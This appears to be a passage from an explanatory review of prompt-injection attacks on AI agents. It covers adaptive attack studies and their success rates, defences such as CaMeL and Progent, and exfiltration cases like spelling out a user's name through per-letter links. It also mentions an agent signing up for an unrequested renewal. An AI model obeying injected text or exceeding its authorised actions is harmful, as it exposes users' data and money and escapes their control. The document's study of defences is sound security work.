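Two studies from November 2026 tested adaptive attacks on current models and reported very different success rates. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis describe a program that writes one injection for each of 132 listed methods, then revises those that fail, making up to 529 attempts per scenario. A second version instead repeatedly revises AgentDojo's standard attack.

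On Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, the standard attack succeeded in 10.4% of AgentDojo's scenarios. Revising the attack raised the success rate to 68.2%, and a rival program trained through reinforcement learning reached 84.1%. Working through the whole list of techniques succeeded in only 42.9% of scenarios, but it found successful attacks using 31 of the list's 34 broader techniques, compared with 21 for the rival program. A developer who wants varied training examples might therefore prefer the program that works through the list, despite its lower success rate.

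Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack. The standard attack worked in 4 of 97 scenarios, and no program succeeded in more than 6, even with hundreds of attempts. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI did 20% to 50% better than competing programs on this model, but this is a lead of only one or two scenarios.

AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write its attacks, so a stronger attacker might have done better against Haiku. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that the attacker's ability matters a lot. In the study, 16 copies of a model worked in eight teams, sharing notes and their best attempts, and together could test up to 320 texts in each scenario.

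The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the injected text asked the agent to record blood pressure readings. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model may refuse a harmful request because of the harm, even if it can't tell that the instruction came from the wrong source. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

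With Gemini 4 Argon, a leading Google model, as the attacker, the results were:

| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The last three are Chinese open models, and they offered almost no resistance. Argon was by far the most robust target and also the most effective attacker. The weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash broke none of the scenarios against Argon within 150 attempts. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the attack success rate was 27% when it wrote the attacks itself and 66% when Argon wrote them. The rate rose to 95% in a run where Argon could save successful methods and reuse them in later scenarios.

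Gemini 4 Argon resisted static attacks very well but failed in a third of scenarios on the new test. Kurakin and colleagues note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time when testers replay attacks from Gray Swan's competition.

Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk to an ordinary user. Google DeepMind turned off the filters and other protections around its models for the main test. The attackers also received a score for near misses, which a real attacker would rarely get. In a smaller test with the protections on, a version of the swarm attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in 6 of them (7.5%) within 25 attempts each. This test also used harmful goals and a weaker attacking model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the protections.

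### The case for imperfect defences

Developers accept that these defences offer no guarantee. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that "no model is completely immune" and that it aimed to make attacks harder, costlier and more complex. Weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is, according to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, so Google DeepMind, like outside researchers, tests its models with strong automated ones.

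Training did make such attacks harder. SecurityWeek reports that TAP, the automated method that Hofer and colleagues later used against GPT-5, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario, but 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. That rate is still high, but the attacker now needs more attempts, and each failure could alert the user or the company.

Google also argues that several defences together force attackers to use methods that are easier to notice or take more resources. Besides training, Gemini has classifiers that look for injections, reminders to the model to stay on the user's task, requests for the user's confirmation, and a filter for suspicious links. Such a filter could stop an attack like EchoLeak even after the model had accepted the attacker's instruction.

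Lower success rates help most against attackers who send the same text to many people. If an injection works on 10% of the 10,000 agents that read it, the attacker can expect 1,000 victims. At 1%, the expected number falls to 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. That drop may also make some crimes unprofitable.

The case for these defences is weaker when an attacker can practise on a copy of the target and needs to succeed only once. On Qwen3.6-35B, one AutoPI attempt used about 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time, so all 529 attempts would take just over five minutes. Practising against a company's model is harder because the company can watch for repeated attacks and block the account. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on training the model, because the models that write the attacks are improving too.

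## System designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

Designers can assume that a model will sometimes obey an injected instruction despite filters and training, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so an attacker can't remove them by persuading the model. The limits also make the agent less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes 11 researchers who recommend restricting agents so that they can no longer carry out arbitrary tasks.

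### CaMeL: a plan the attacker can't change

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). In Willison's design, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never receives outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by labels, such as "summary 1".

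*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the DeepMind team found in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, such as deleting files. But the attacker's text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant then sends the document there.

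CaMeL fixes this by tracking where each piece of data came from. It would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Another program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted, because other people can edit them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an email address and a document name.
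4. The interpreter tags both as untrusted too, because they came from the notes. It fetches the document and tags it with a list of the people who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

The policy might allow an email only if the user typed the recipient's address or has already listed it as trusted. The attacker's address fails this test, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. Bob's real address also fails if the user has neither typed nor listed it, because the tag shows where an address came from but not whether it is Bob's.

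An attacker could still replace Bob's address with another trusted contact's. If that contact isn't on the list of permitted readers, the system would block the email, but otherwise the email would go to the wrong person.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the users' tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

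This zero is stronger evidence than a filter's near-zero score on the same test, because CaMeL doesn't need to recognise an attack to block it. But CaMeL's protection depends on correct tags and policies. It trusts the user's request, so the tags are wrong if the user pastes an attacker's text into that request. Users or developers also have to write the policies and keep them up to date.

Information can also leak indirectly. Suppose a plan opens a web page only if a private file mentions a merger. The page's owner learns about the merger from the visit, although the agent never sent the file. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two similar leaks, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger.

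CaMeL also checks each action only when the plan reaches it. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects a computer, a step that requires another team's approval. If the plan never asks for approval, CaMeL detects the omission only after the investigation is finished. Their extension checks the plan before it starts and shows the privileged model how the plan would break the rule, so the model can add the missing step. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

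### Progent: permissions for each tool call

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead sits between an existing agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. A rule can allow a tool call only if it has certain details, such as a particular recipient, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In one example of how Progent works, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model uses this request to write an initial policy that allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes new rules that allow reading emails and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model limits posting to that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to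 a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

The model that updates the policy reads untrusted text, so an attacker could try to make it add permissions. Progent therefore compares each new policy *P*′ with the old policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

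A new policy passes the test if the old one already allowed everything it allows. For example, changing the permitted Slack recipient from anyone to Alice passes, but changing it from Alice to Eve needs approval because it adds a call that the old policy blocked. A program that solves logical formulas compares the two policies, without a language model.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. For this test, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every request for more permissions, as a careless user might. The comparison of policies therefore gave no protection, and the result depended on GPT-4o writing sensible rules. The first policy alone, written before the agent had read any outside text, cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, the rate fell to 0%.

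### An independent test of Progent

Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the model that updates the policy, again with automatic approval. Two used planted instructions to allow more tools, and the third used an automated search for effective injections. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

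In June 2026, the same paper reported a new test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. The test's adaptive attack disguised the attacker's request as a routine step the user had already authorised. The table shows average attack success over three runs in three of AgentDojo's environments.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
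|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the standard attack's success by about five-sixths, and the adaptive attack did no better overall. But the adaptive attack was weak. Its disguise probably made the request less forceful, so the agent itself was less likely to follow it. The researchers also used only one handwritten template and did not refine it by trial and error, the method used in the attacks that broke the filters.

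Progent also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Some attacks may have failed simply because the agent got less done.

Stronger evidence comes from tests with AutoDojo, the low-budget program that rewrites injections after seeing which ones succeed. Ma and colleagues report that five defences kept the standard attack's success rate near zero on GPT-4o-mini, and that AutoDojo raised the rate against all of them except Progent.

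Letting a model write the policy is still a weak point. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's output could lead the update step to relax the rules. A developer could refuse all new permissions automatically, but then the agent couldn't finish Alice's to-do list. People could write the rules by hand instead, but the same paper describes this as error-prone.

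### Least privilege and human approval

Progent applies least privilege, an old principle of computer security that gives a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent fixing a bug. The agent can read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it can't deploy the change. If a file contains instructions to install unapproved software and turn off a security test, rules outside the model block both actions.

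Limiting access to tools isn't always enough. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices detects that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for such commitments.

Many of these designs leave a decision to the user when the rules don't settle it. People who see many permission requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

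Willison describes a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers in which each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, which decides on actions without asking the user each time, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

Progent's 0% result with human review therefore looks optimistic. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address. However, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, and people may pay more attention to rare requests.

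### Keeping three abilities apart

A simpler rule limits which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users who connect their own tools to avoid giving an agent all three abilities that data theft requires: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. It counts access to sensitive systems together with access to private data, and changing things together with sending data out. An agent may have at most two of the three in one session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. Meta shows how an email assistant could follow the rule, and each option has a cost:

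| Ability restricted | Change to the assistant | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted text | It reads email only from trusted senders | Help with email from strangers |
| Access to private data | It works in a test environment without real data | Help with the real inbox |
| Communicating freely | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

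Willison argues that a system's ability to communicate outward is usually the easiest to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, restricts it by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection could still make an answer less accurate.

It is hard to find every route by which data can leave a system. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. A researcher exploited the permission to follow links by building a site with a separate link for each letter. The site got Claude to spell out the user's name by following these links, which revealed the name one letter at a time. The researcher also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that permission.

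In another case, Anthropic's Cowork assistant could send data only to approved sites, but these included Anthropic's own service. Researchers made the assistant upload the user's files there under an attacker's account.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

These designs work best when the user's request specifies what the agent should do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 34 could not handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. CaMeL's plan can include a conditional step, such as adding an event to the calendar if an email contains a meeting request. But if the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the privileged model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to see the list.

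Wang and colleagues built a test called AgentPI for such tasks and ran it on GPT-4o-mini. They did not test CaMeL. Progent stopped nearly all the attacks that tried to make the agent use an unauthorised tool. It gave little protection when planted text changed an account number that the agent had to copy, added a made-up fact that determined which of two actions the agent took, or interfered with a calculation. In these cases, the agent used a permitted tool, but for the wrong reason or with the wrong details.

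Progent also completed fewer than 30% of the ordinary tasks in this test. It took about a fifth less time than an agent with no defence, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its refusing tasks early. Most of AgentDojo's tasks depend less on outside text, so CaMeL's 77% probably overstates how useful it would be here.

CaMeL would detect that the account number came from an untrusted bill. But if the number appears nowhere else, CaMeL can only refuse the payment or ask the user, who may not know the right number either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) similarly argues that defences that separate instructions from data become less useful when the user wants the agent to act on the data.

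*ARGUS* (2026), which introduces another test built around such tasks, combines protection and usefulness in one score:

score = (1 − attack success rate) × share of users' tasks completed

The agent in the June 2026 test of Progent would score 0.742 × 0.452 = 0.34 without a defence and 0.958 × 0.271 = 0.26 with Progent. CaMeL would score 0.77. An agent that completes 84% of tasks would score lower than CaMeL if more than about 8% of attacks succeeded. These comparisons are rough because *ARGUS* counts tasks completed without an attack, while the figures here were measured under attack.

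The score also doesn't measure how much harm an attack does. A bank might accept Progent's loss of usefulness to prevent a few fraudulent transfers, while someone who only wants summaries of public web pages would have little reason to.

Limits on tools give much less protection to a system that only gives a verdict. CaMeL's developers say explicitly that it does not aim to stop attacks that change only what a model writes. If a fact-checker used CaMeL and found a planted page dating the Tarrow Dam to 1962, the quarantined model could return "Supported" without breaking any rule. An instruction hidden in the page could produce the same verdict. CaMeL would stop the page from making the checker send emails or delete files, and its tags could show that the verdict relied on an untrusted page, but not whether the date was right.

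Shi and colleagues left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests for a related reason. Both attacks misled the agent into choosing a different but real hotel. The researchers argue that someone who controls the information about a hotel doesn't need a prompt injection, because they can change the information itself, which would fool a person too.
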